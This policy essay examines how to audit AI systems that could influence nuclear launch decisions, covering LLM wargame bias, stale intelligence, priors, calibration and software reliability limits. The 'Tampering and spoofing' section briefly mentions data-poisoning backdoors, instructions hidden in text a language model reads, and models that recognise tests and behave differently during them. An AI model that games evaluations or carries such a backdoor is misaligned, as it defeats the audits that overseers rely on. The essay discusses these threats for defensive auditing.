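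Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe to use. On that view, wargames run with language models should not inform planning, doctrine or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for that use. These experiments support that caution, because GPT-5.2 had no single nuclear threshold for a test to discover. Its answers depended heavily on the rules and wording it was given. An auditor would therefore have to test the complete system that a government intended to use, with its actual instructions, documents and language.

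### Newer models

Developers have since released newer models than those the three studies tested. Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Touchent ran every experiment on 1 March 2026. Jensen and colleagues collected answers between July and October 2026, but the models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were by then no longer their developers' latest.

Evidence on the newer models is thin. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in November that included the Claude 5.5 models. In one scenario, which does not involve a nuclear strike despite the title, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians in the model's own country. Destroying the battery would kill 1,000 enemy civilians.

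Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 3 when they were Israeli, and in 13 when they were French. It struck in 21 when they were from a fictional country, in 26 when they were Russian, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. When Claude played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it played China, it never struck the United States.

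These differences are too large to be due to chance, although they come from one short scenario and might change with its wording. Unlike the benchmark, this experiment varied the identity of the enemy. The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. If models of the same generation from one company can differ this much, a government that replaced one with another would have to repeat its tests.

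## Where bias enters a threshold, and the test for each kind

Bias can enter a launch threshold through training data, intelligence files, assumed probabilities, sensors, wording or code, and no single test would catch all of it. For example, software could give accurate probabilities for ordinary missile launches and still depend on an assumption about an enemy, even if nobody has reviewed that assumption for ten years.

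The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard way to examine AI before it enters American NC3. Evaluators would measure how often the AI presents false content as fact, how readily operators defer to it and how it behaves under attack. These tests cover faults that any AI system can have. A launch threshold needs further tests because its priors and loss values can be biased even if the software works perfectly.

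| Source of bias | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trace the origin of every example; test on a type of attack left out of training | Accuracy collapses on the unfamiliar type, or confidence stays high when the answers are wrong |
| Stale or uneven intelligence | Check dates and coverage; insert an expired record | The expired record changes nothing, or a user can dismiss the warning unnoticed |
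| Priors and loss values | Require them in writing, then vary them | The recommendation flips within the range of values that informed people hold |
| Dependent sensors | Introduce one fault into equipment that several sensors share | Confidence rises as if the sensors had confirmed each other |
| Irrelevant features | Swap country, language, wording and option order; repeat every run | The answer shifts with a feature that officials had declared irrelevant |
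| Miscalibration | Compare stated probabilities with the outcomes of known launches | The two disagree, overall or for one country |
| Tampering and spoofing | Let an independent team attack the system | The team changes the recommendation without the operators noticing |

### Simulated attacks

Warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated attacks, so an auditor would start by tracing each training example to a satellite recording or a simulator and noting its date and who labelled it.

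An algorithm can learn the wrong distinction if its examples of attacks and harmless launches come from different sources. Suppose all the harmless examples are recordings of real launches, while all the attacks come from a simulator. Simulated data often differ from real data in small ways, such as having cleaner backgrounds, so the algorithm could score almost perfectly by telling simulated data from real data, without learning anything about attacks. It might then dismiss a real attack and sound the alarm at a training tape. To check for this, the auditor could simulate some harmless launches and compare their alarm rate with that of real recordings of similar launches. If the simulated launches set off many more alarms, the algorithm is responding to signs of simulation rather than signs of attack.

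Developers normally test an algorithm on examples they kept out of its training. If they choose those examples at random, the test and training attacks come from the same simulator and reflect the same assumptions about how a war would start. A harder test leaves a whole type of attack out of training, such as submarine launches, and then tests the algorithm only on that type. Some loss of accuracy would be normal. The worst result would be an algorithm that misjudges most of the unfamiliar attacks while reporting 99 per cent confidence, because officers would have no reason to step in.

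Even the types of attack left out of training are ones that somebody imagined. Petrov expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and designers who agreed might never simulate one with five. Developers could train the system on one team's simulator and test it on another that a second team built separately. But both teams would still rely on what their government knew about the enemy's weapons, so neither could simulate a missile the government didn't know about.

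### Stale intelligence and the Minab school strike

Warning software may also depend on stored records, such as the locations of missile bases or the launches that other governments have announced. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 is a non-nuclear example of the harm that outdated records can cause, though much about it is still disputed.

The strike took place on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 children were killed, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the strike.

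It is unclear how much AI contributed. According to Outlook India, Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

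These accounts may all be true. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) say that AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended. Software can work as intended and still pass on an old record. Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. At that pace, people may have had little time to question each record.

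Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings for "expediency", even though the warnings showed that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. An auditor who checked only whether the records had dates would have passed such a database. A better test is to insert an expired record and follow it through to the recommendation. The system fails if the record has the same effect as a fresh one, or if a user can dismiss the warning without having to justify doing so to anyone.

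Checking dates can miss an outdated entry, because a clerk can mark it as reviewed without looking at new images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This should help if the AI compares the files with recent images, but it will confirm the mistake if it uses the same old ones.

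Uneven coverage is harder to spot, because a missing file has no date to check. Suppose one country always announces its missile tests and another never does. An unannounced launch is a warning sign if it comes from the first country, but means little if it comes from the second. Software that treats both launches alike will overrate the danger from the second country. An auditor could test for this by deleting the first country's announcements, then checking whether the software reacts more strongly to that country's unannounced launches than to the second country's.

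### Priors and loss values

An auditor should ask a threshold's designers for a written record of its prior and loss values, with reasons, a date and the name of the person responsible. The auditor can then vary these values and report where the recommendation changes from "wait" to "launch".

Suppose both sensors in the earlier Bayes' rule example give an alarm. The table shows how high the prior would have to be for the alarms to justify a launch.

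| How many times worse a mistaken launch is than waiting during a real attack | Prior needed if the sensors are independent | Prior needed if one sensor repeats half of the other's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 21 |
| 999 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 3 |
| 9,999 | 1 in 99 | 5 in 6 |

With a peacetime prior of one in a million, the advice is "wait" everywhere in the table, and it would change only if the prior were too low by a factor of about 100. With a crisis prior of one in a thousand and independent sensors, the advice is "launch" if a mistaken launch is judged 99 times worse than waiting, and only just "wait" if it is judged 999 times worse. Advice that depends on such a judgement fails the test. This does not prove that the designers chose biased values, but a president should know before a crisis how much the advice depends on those values.

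A machine-learning system's training data contain a prior, even if its developers never chose one. If half the examples are attacks, the algorithm learns to treat attacks and harmless events as equally common. A reported 99.9 per cent probability of attack then means that the evidence is 999 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm. If the real prior is one in a million, that evidence implies a probability of only about 0.1 per cent. Correcting the output takes one line of arithmetic, provided someone recorded the proportion of attacks in the training data.

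Varying the numbers will not expose a mistake that everyone shares, because people with the same false belief will choose a narrow range around it. The KGB could have varied every weight in VRYAN without questioning its assumption that American superiority would lead to an attack.

### Sensors that fail together

The quickest way to find out whether two sensors are independent is to break something they share, such as a clock, a communication link or a message format. If a fault in a shared clock sets off both alarms and the software treats the alarms as independent, it has counted one fault as two pieces of evidence.

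The auditor should also disconnect a sensor without warning. An algorithm trained on simulations in which the enemy always begins by destroying radars could learn to treat any outage, even one caused by a broken cable, as some evidence of an attack, as NORAD once did.

The hardest test is to play a complete, realistic training tape into the live system, with the weapons disconnected and the officers in charge informed. Nobody should expect software that receives only sensor data to pass, so the auditor is testing the arrangements around it, such as whether officers can telephone a radar site and whether the site's staff have their own display.

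Auditors can introduce only the faults they think of, and before June 1980 few engineers would have suggested testing for a chip that turned zeros into twos.

### Features that should not matter

To test whether an irrelevant feature affects a system's output, an auditor changes that feature and holds everything else constant. For a language model that drafts options, the auditor asks the same question with a different country, language, wording or order of options. Benchmark tests have found that many models give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs.

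Jensen and colleagues used a permutation test to separate real differences from chance. To test the effect of the country, they shuffled the country labels among otherwise identical prompts 10,000 times and compared the observed difference with the shuffled ones. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation. With enough runs, however, even a trivial difference will pass this test, so an auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

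An auditor also cannot assume that a model free of bias on one kind of question is free of it on another. In the same benchmark, the order of the options made little difference to answers about escalation, but on arms control questions, which had only two options, Llama chose whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time.

Officials should declare which features are irrelevant before the test, or they may be tempted to explain away the results. The order of a list is easy to declare irrelevant, but the name of a country is much harder because it gives a model information about doctrine and past behaviour.

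Removing a country's name from the input may not prevent bias, because software could infer the country from the launch site or the type of missile. The software can therefore still treat countries differently, and a test that swaps only the name would not detect this.

### Calibration against known launches

Real missile tests and space launches provide the best outcomes for checking probabilities. Suppose software estimates how likely each rising object is to be a ballistic missile rather than a space rocket. The auditor gathers all the launches the software rated at about 80 per cent. If there are 50, about 40 should have been missiles. If only 25 were, the software is overconfident at that level.

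Opposite errors can cancel out in overall figures. If the software rates one country's launches 20 points too high and another's 20 points too low, and the two launch equally often, the average will look perfect. The auditor therefore needs separate results for each country, and preferably for each sensor and season too. Calibration alone does not make software useful. If 30 per cent of all launches were missiles, software that gave every launch a 30 per cent probability of being a missile would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish missiles from other launches.

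A larger problem is that none of these launches was an attack. The records can show whether software recognises a missile and predicts where it will land, but not whether its probability of attack is right, because software that always put that probability at zero would have a perfect record. Most tests also involve a single missile from a known site, while the launches that matter would come in a crisis and perhaps in large numbers.

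Calibration testing therefore supports a detection threshold much better than a decision threshold. Officials may mistake success in detection for evidence that the decision threshold is sound. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. A certificate showing excellent results on 500 missile tests could create such a period, just as a label of extensive testing made the West Point cadets more willing to change their answers.

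### Tampering and spoofing

The tests so far are for accidental bias, but an enemy might create a bias deliberately. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an attacker could poison the training data or alter the code to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Once the system is in use, they might feed it misleading sensor data or hide instructions in text that a language model reads.

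A red team, a group that plays the attacker, would try all of these. Some members should know how the system works, as a spy might, and others should start with no inside knowledge, to show what an outsider could do. The Federation wants such exercises to cover the operators as well as the software. It also recommends testing how far operators defer to AI under realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

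A red team can miss a backdoor because the trigger could be an unusual combination of readings that only the person who planted it knows, and random testing would almost never produce it. In 2026, researchers reported further evidence that poisoned data can leave a model with hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The best defence starts before the audit, with a record of where the data came from and who changed the code.

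Developers and government testers also reported in 2026 that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently during tests could pass all of those in the table above. This problem applies much more to language models and similar systems than to software that only classifies heat plumes. Auditors can make tests harder to spot by replaying recorded live data at unannounced times, but they cannot be sure they have removed every clue.

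The choice of auditor also matters. The Federation suggests that STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two policy offices help write the rules. STRATCOM would then apply them with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. STRATCOM knows best how officers would use the software, but it would also be judging a system it operates and may have requested. A red team that reported to somebody else would have less reason to judge the system leniently.

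### The same launches from two countries

An example with invented figures shows how an auditor could separate a justified difference between countries from bias. The auditor runs recordings of 1,000 harmless launches through the warning software twice, changing only the label from country A to country B. The software should sound an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is at least 5 per cent. It sounds 10 alarms for A and 90 for B.

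The designers have written down their priors. They assume that one launch in 1,000 from A is an attack, and one in 100 from B. They have also recorded how common they believe each kind of flight path to be, and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

| Flight path | Share of harmless launches | Share of attacks | Probability of attack, country A | Probability of attack, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 94% | 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
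| Unusual | 5% | 35% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Attack-like | 1% | 60% | 5.7% | 38% |

With these figures, a launch by A should set off an alarm only if its path is attack-like, which is true of 10 recordings. A launch by B should set one off if its path is either attack-like or unusual, which is true of 60. The priors therefore account for 50 of the 80 extra alarms for B. The other 30 came from routine launches, which the software must have treated as nearly 100 times more suspicious than the designers' figures justify.

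Even those 30 might be legitimate. If B normally tests its missiles over its own territory, a path that is routine for A could be rare among B's harmless launches, and so would be stronger evidence of an attack when B uses it. Launch records can show whether this is true. If they show no such pattern, the software is biased, because it gives B's name more weight than anything its designers know about B can justify.

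Giving both countries the same prior and checking whether the gap disappears can mislead an auditor. With A's low prior for both, the software might sound 10 alarms for each, because its overestimate of the threat from B would no longer push any routine launch past 5 per cent. With B's higher prior for both, it would sound 60 for A and 90 for B. The auditor should therefore compare the probabilities as well as the number of alarms.

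The 50 alarms explained by the priors are harder to judge. B might complain that, even after engineers fix the fault, its harmless launches cause six times as many alarms as identical launches by A. The engineers could equalise the rates by making the software sound an alarm only for attack-like paths, whichever country launched the missile. But the software would then sound an alarm for an attack-like launch by A with a 5.7 per cent chance of being an attack, and not for an unusual launch by B with a 6.6 per cent chance.

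In this example, the software cannot give the two countries equal false-alarm rates and also hold them to the same probability standard. The second is easier to defend, because an alarm is supposed to reflect danger. But that defence works only if B really is ten times as likely as A to attack.

### Who could supply a neutral reference point

Jensen and colleagues write that calling a difference between countries a bias "would require a neutral reference point". They cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which language models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. One reader might call this prejudice and another a fair response to Russia's conduct. Repeating the test would not show which was right.

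The detection threshold can be tested against a good reference, the record of which launches happened and where the missiles landed. An agency that does not run the warning system could keep this record, and outsiders could check part of it because other governments and private observers also see many launches.

An auditor can check a doctrinal threshold against the government's written policy. If the policy rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, software that recommends one fails the test. The test doesn't assess whether the policy itself is wise. Where the policy is deliberately vague, as American policy is, the auditor has much less to check the software against.

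The prior can't be checked against a true value, since nobody can observe the probability that a country will attack. The best substitute may be a range of expert estimates. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios and warn that experts can disagree starkly, so one or two would not be enough. Each expert should give an estimate before seeing the software's or anyone else's. The software's owners should have to explain a prior that falls outside the range, but an auditor has little basis for calling a prior within it biased.

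A panel drawn from one country's security establishment may share that country's fears. The government could add specialists from allied and neutral countries, who would not need secret data to judge how likely a state is to start a nuclear war. It could also ask its own officers what probability B should give to an identical American launch. If they find a prior of one in 100 reasonable for B but outrageous when B applies it to the United States, they should have to explain the difference, though they may have good reasons for it.

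Auditors can also find some errors without knowing the right answer. If the software's prior probability of attack is ten times as high for B as for A, while the government's latest intelligence estimate is the same for both, at least one of these sources is wrong. Auditors can also ask what evidence would lower the prior, then check whether the prior fell when such evidence arrived. The KGB's list of indicators would have failed this test because it contained no signs that counted against an attack.

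An auditor could certify only that a prior's owners had stated it, explained it, kept it up to date and exposed it to people who disagreed. A prejudiced official who documented all of this might still pass, and this weakness limits what "unbiased" could mean on an audit certificate.

Loss values have no neutral reference either, because they are moral and political judgements. An auditor should ask whether someone with the authority to make them did so knowingly. The auditor can also check whether the software applies them consistently, by holding the evidence and the prior fixed and changing only the nationality of the people who would die. Claude Sonnet 5.5's choices varied widely in an informal test of this kind. A government might defend valuing its own citizens more highly, but it should have to state that preference openly instead of inheriting it from a model's training.

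### What transparency adds

Many of these tests are possible only if developers and operators keep good records. Model documentation is the developers' written account of a system, including its training data, intended use and known weaknesses. For a launch threshold, it should also state the prior, the proportion of attacks in the training data and how heavily training penalised each kind of mistake. An auditor could not recover these choices from the system's behaviour alone.

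Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They also describe deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. An auditor can replay an alarm in such a system with one thing changed and know that the change caused any difference in the output. But determinism does not make a system understandable. A neural network with its randomness switched off can give the same answer every time, and its developers may still not know why.

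Some software generates explanations of its output, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most affected its answer. This can expose a crude error, such as an algorithm relying on the time stamp in the corner. But Lin warns that machine learning on its own can offer only statistical explanations, not causal ones. If someone loaded a realistic training tape by mistake, the alarm would be false even though the software might correctly list the bright plumes and threatening flight paths it had responded to.

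A decision log records what data the system received, which software version was running, what the system recommended and what people did next. Investigators could use it to find out whether an officer had dismissed a warning that the data was old. But a log that starts only when the system issues an alert would not record an attack the system missed, so the system should also save a sample of the signals it discards.

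Records are useful only to people who are allowed to see them. Cohen's sources said Central Command restricted the interviews from the Minab investigation to a handful of officers, even though other commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them. By early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Democratic senators were still demanding the findings more than four months after the strike.

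The Defense Intelligence Agency, which usually carries out those reviews, had reason to be careful. Its 2025 assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Cohen reports that the assessment outraged the White House and that the agency's director later lost his job. Auditors of a nuclear threshold might have to tell a president something just as unwelcome, and would be more likely to do so if the president could not easily fire them.

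## How much testing can prove about a rare failure

A warning system could pass every test for bias and still, very rarely, mistake a false alarm for an attack. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year. No practical amount of testing could show that a complete launch system, including the people in it, meets that limit.

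### A ceiling on accidental launches

The idea comes from American nuclear power regulation. Regulators at first required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without working out how likely each accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated those probabilities by tracing how one failure could lead to another. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted a benchmark of less than a 1 in a million chance per year that a reactor would have an accident releasing a large amount of radioactive material.

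A numerical goal leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because states will use AI in different ways and the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. They object that a promise to keep a human in the loop prescribes a safeguard without limiting how often it may fail.

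To estimate the risk, they would use an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard. As an invented example, suppose AI reports a nonexistent attack twice a year. Suppose also that a software check, the warning officers and the president would each fail to catch one false report in 100. The chance of an accidental launch is 2 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 2 in a million per year, which is 20 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the three safeguards together could miss no more than one false report in 20 million.

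That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one false report in 1,000 were convincing enough to get past all three, the risk would be at least 2 in 1,000 per year, or 20,000 times the ceiling.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10 million is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises about human control are inadequate. But without a way to measure the risk, states also couldn't tell how much human control reduces it.

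Their proposal also has two different goals, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use and that the risk should stay below the ceiling. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 per cent a year, about 90,000 times the ceiling. If that is roughly right, existing systems already exceed the ceiling, and AI that halved the risk would meet the first goal but still leave the risk far above the ceiling.

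The ceiling also covers only false alarms. Software that dismissed every alarm would meet it but never detect an attack. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because designers trade some safety from the system's own faults for safety from the enemy. A government would therefore need a second limit, for missed attacks, and choosing the two limits would involve the same value judgement as choosing a launch threshold.

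### What a run of successes proves

Suppose testers give a system n false alarms and it handles all of them correctly. If its chance of a mistake on each alarm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out any value of p that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely. For large n, this puts an upper limit on p of about 3/n. Similarly, n years of operation without a mistake put an upper limit of about 3/n on the yearly rate of mistakes.

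To show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year, testers would need about 30 million years of operation without a failure. They could count alarms instead of years. If a system faced an assumed 1,000 serious alarms a year, it would have to mishandle fewer than one in 10 billion to stay below that limit. Showing this would take about 30 billion test alarms without a mistake.

| False alarms handled without a mistake | Highest mistake rate not ruled out | Mistaken launch signals at that rate, with 1,000 alarms a year | Time to test software at 1,000 alarms a second | Time to test one crew at ten minutes an alarm, without breaks |
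|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | One every 3 years | 10 seconds | 10 weeks |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | One every 330 years | 17 minutes | 19 years |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | One every 330,000 years | 12 days | 19,000 years |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | One every 10 million years | Almost a year | 570,000 years |

If there were fewer alarms, each could be allowed more risk, so fewer tests would be needed. There were 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, and at that rate about 2.3 billion tests would be enough.

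One mistake during the test would raise the required number of alarms from 30 billion to about 47 billion. Engineers would presumably want to fix the fault, but then they would have a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software much less reliable, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long run without failures. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one answer can change many others.

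At NASA, Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, a computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at the same time would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

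As a shortcut, engineers could measure how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs, and then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of debugging. But if the trend continued, finding the last bug they had to remove would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

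Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. If a fault caused an accidental launch at that rate, the rate would still be 2,000 times the ceiling.

They also calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, the observer should give it just a 50 per cent chance of running for at least as long again before it fails. After ten years without a failure, for example, the chance of another ten would be 50 per cent.

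### Simulated alarms

Computers can generate 30 billion alarms for testing. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system received one input a day and testers could run ten a second, the average wait for a failure at their aviation standard would fall to about 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second. Serious missile alarms are much less frequent, so the exception could apply to warning software.

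Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster, cheaper computers had made enormous simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. If the marking program and the software being tested are built on the same mistaken assumption, the program could mark the same wrong answer as correct 30 billion times.

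The 3/n rule also requires test alarms to be representative, with each kind appearing about as often as in real use. Suppose one real alarm in a million has a cause that nobody put into the simulator, and the software mistakes a tenth of those alarms for attacks. At 1,000 alarms a year, software that had passed every test would still send a mistaken launch signal about once every 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times the ceiling.

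Only real alarms could reveal the missing cause, because the simulator would never produce it, however many alarms it generated. But there are too few real alarms: sixty years at 1,000 a year would provide 60,000. Even if engineers compared all of these with a simulator built without them and found no missing causes, they could conclude only that such causes account for fewer than about one alarm in 20,000.

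The past may also be a poor guide to a crisis. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's good results in one environment do not establish its reliability in another. In a crisis, jamming, false data or damaged equipment might produce signals that officers had never seen in peacetime.

Saltini and Pan's ceiling applies to the whole chain, including the people, and testers cannot speed up human decisions. Testing officers on 30 billion alarms would take 100 crews 5,700 years. The officers would also know, or soon guess, that almost every alarm was a drill. Testers could replace them with a computer model of how officers behave, but would then need evidence that the model was accurate to within one mistake in billions.

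### Proofs, backups and safety cases

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. Engineers might prove, for example, that a program never passes on a launch recommendation unless two separate data lines report missiles. But Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper points out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of a system rather than to the system in the real world. If someone played a realistic training tape into both data lines, the program would satisfy the proven rule and still pass on a false alarm.

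Proof is also harder to apply to a neural network that recognises missiles. Engineers may be able to prove that small changes in an image will not change the network's answer, but they cannot prove that the answer is right, because they have no exact definition of what every missile looks like.

Another approach is to use several programs written by separate teams. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input. This weakens Lowther and McGiffin's case for requiring several algorithms to agree before a launch.

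A more promising arrangement pairs complex software with a check so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that assessors should estimate this "probability of perfection" separately from a failure rate. Suppose the complex software misjudges one false alarm in 10,000, and the simple check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. Both must fail to produce a mistaken signal, so the probability of one is at most 1 in 10 million per alarm. Assessors can multiply the two figures because the second concerns whether a fault exists, rather than which alarms would trigger it. But at 1,000 alarms a year, the risk from even this pair could be 1,000 times the ceiling.

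A safety case can combine tests, proofs and design arguments, but the result depends heavily on how sure assessors are that the whole argument is sound. Suppose they are 99.9 per cent sure, and the risk is 1 in 10 million per year if the argument is sound but 1 per cent per year if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong.

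A good track record helps only a little. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper gives an 11 in 12 chance that a development method will meet its reliability target again if it has done so ten times out of ten and assessors know nothing else about it.

Civilian industries have not solved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Even so, requirements have become stricter. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million each time it had to act, and the requirement for a later British reactor design was 1 in a billion.

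The limit varies by program. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A small program that compares two numbers is a much better candidate for this than a network that interprets satellite images.

Machine learning makes it harder to infer how well a system will do one task from how well it does another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises the views of more than 60 specialists who met in February 2026. Several called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model that had handled a billion satellite alarms might therefore fail on an easy radar alarm. The Federation's policy options include a special testing regime for nuclear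 uses, which would examine false alarms, changes in a model's performance over time and how well people and AI work together.

Civil nuclear regulators are still learning how to assess AI. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project in which specialists worked through a mock case of AI monitoring power stations in real time.

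If engineers can't measure a component's reliability well enough, they can try to make safety depend less on it. *Design for Validation* recommends this for aircraft. The equivalent for nuclear weapons would be a policy of not launching on warning. A false alarm alone could then not cause a launch, however unreliable the warning software was.

### What the nuclear establishment already checks

American warhead designers have worked to numerical safety limits since the Cold War. In normal conditions, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation during a warhead's lifetime must be no more than 1 in a billion. In an accident such as a fire or crash, the limit is 1 in a million. If the conventional explosive inside a warhead goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than 1 in a million.

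Nobody confirmed this by testing a billion warheads. Engineers can instead expose a physical part to more heat or shock than it should ever meet, and if it survives, they have good reason to trust it under milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software generally lacks this safety margin. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, and surviving a difficult combination does not show that it will survive an easier one. An article in War on the Rocks cites a 2013 case in which a jury attributed a dangerous flaw in Toyota cars to an unforeseen state of the throttle software.

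For software, the Air Force relies heavily on design rules and independent inspection. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) covers programs that help target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. The rules aim to prevent both deliberate unauthorised launches and accidental ones.

The most demanding inspection is a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. It applies to software that can start, alter or validate a "critical signal", such as the command to launch. The inspectors must work for a different company or government organisation from the developers and must look for sabotage as well as mistakes. They write their own tests and keep their methods secret from the developers. The developers may not hire a former inspector for the same program for at least three years. Finally, the inspectors rebuild the software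 and compare it bit by bit with the version the developers delivered.

An audit of a launch threshold could copy much of this. The secrecy would stop developers from tailoring software to the tests, and the final comparison would confirm that the inspected program was the one going into service.

But the rules apply too late in the decision process to cover most of a launch threshold. The Air Force defines a critical signal as starting with an authorised person's intention to use the weapon, so software that influences that intention comes too early to count. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data. By the same reasoning, AI that recommended a launch could avoid the strictest inspection as long as an officer entered the order.

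The manual's chapter headings and verification rules do not mention machine learning, but the rules would still be hard for a neural network to satisfy. The definition of software includes data files and external parameters that affect how a weapon system operates, so it would probably include the millions of numbers that a network learns in training. Inspectors are supposed to be able to understand and easily audit all source code, and coding standards must require deterministic execution. A network can run deterministically, but inspectors could not easily audit it. A program office that could not meet a requirement could apply for a deviation.

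The rules may have changed since then. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) shows staff rewriting the manual in June 2025, with publication expected later that year. One reason for a rewrite was the Pentagon inspector general's review of three types of aircraft that were to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. DefenseMirror's *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification for Aircraft* reports that the Air Force had complied with the certification requirements, but that the inspector general warned that unclear guidance on independent verification could lead the Air Force to certify an aircraft incorrectly. If inspectors need clearer rules for aircraft, they will need them even more for software whose reasoning they cannot read.

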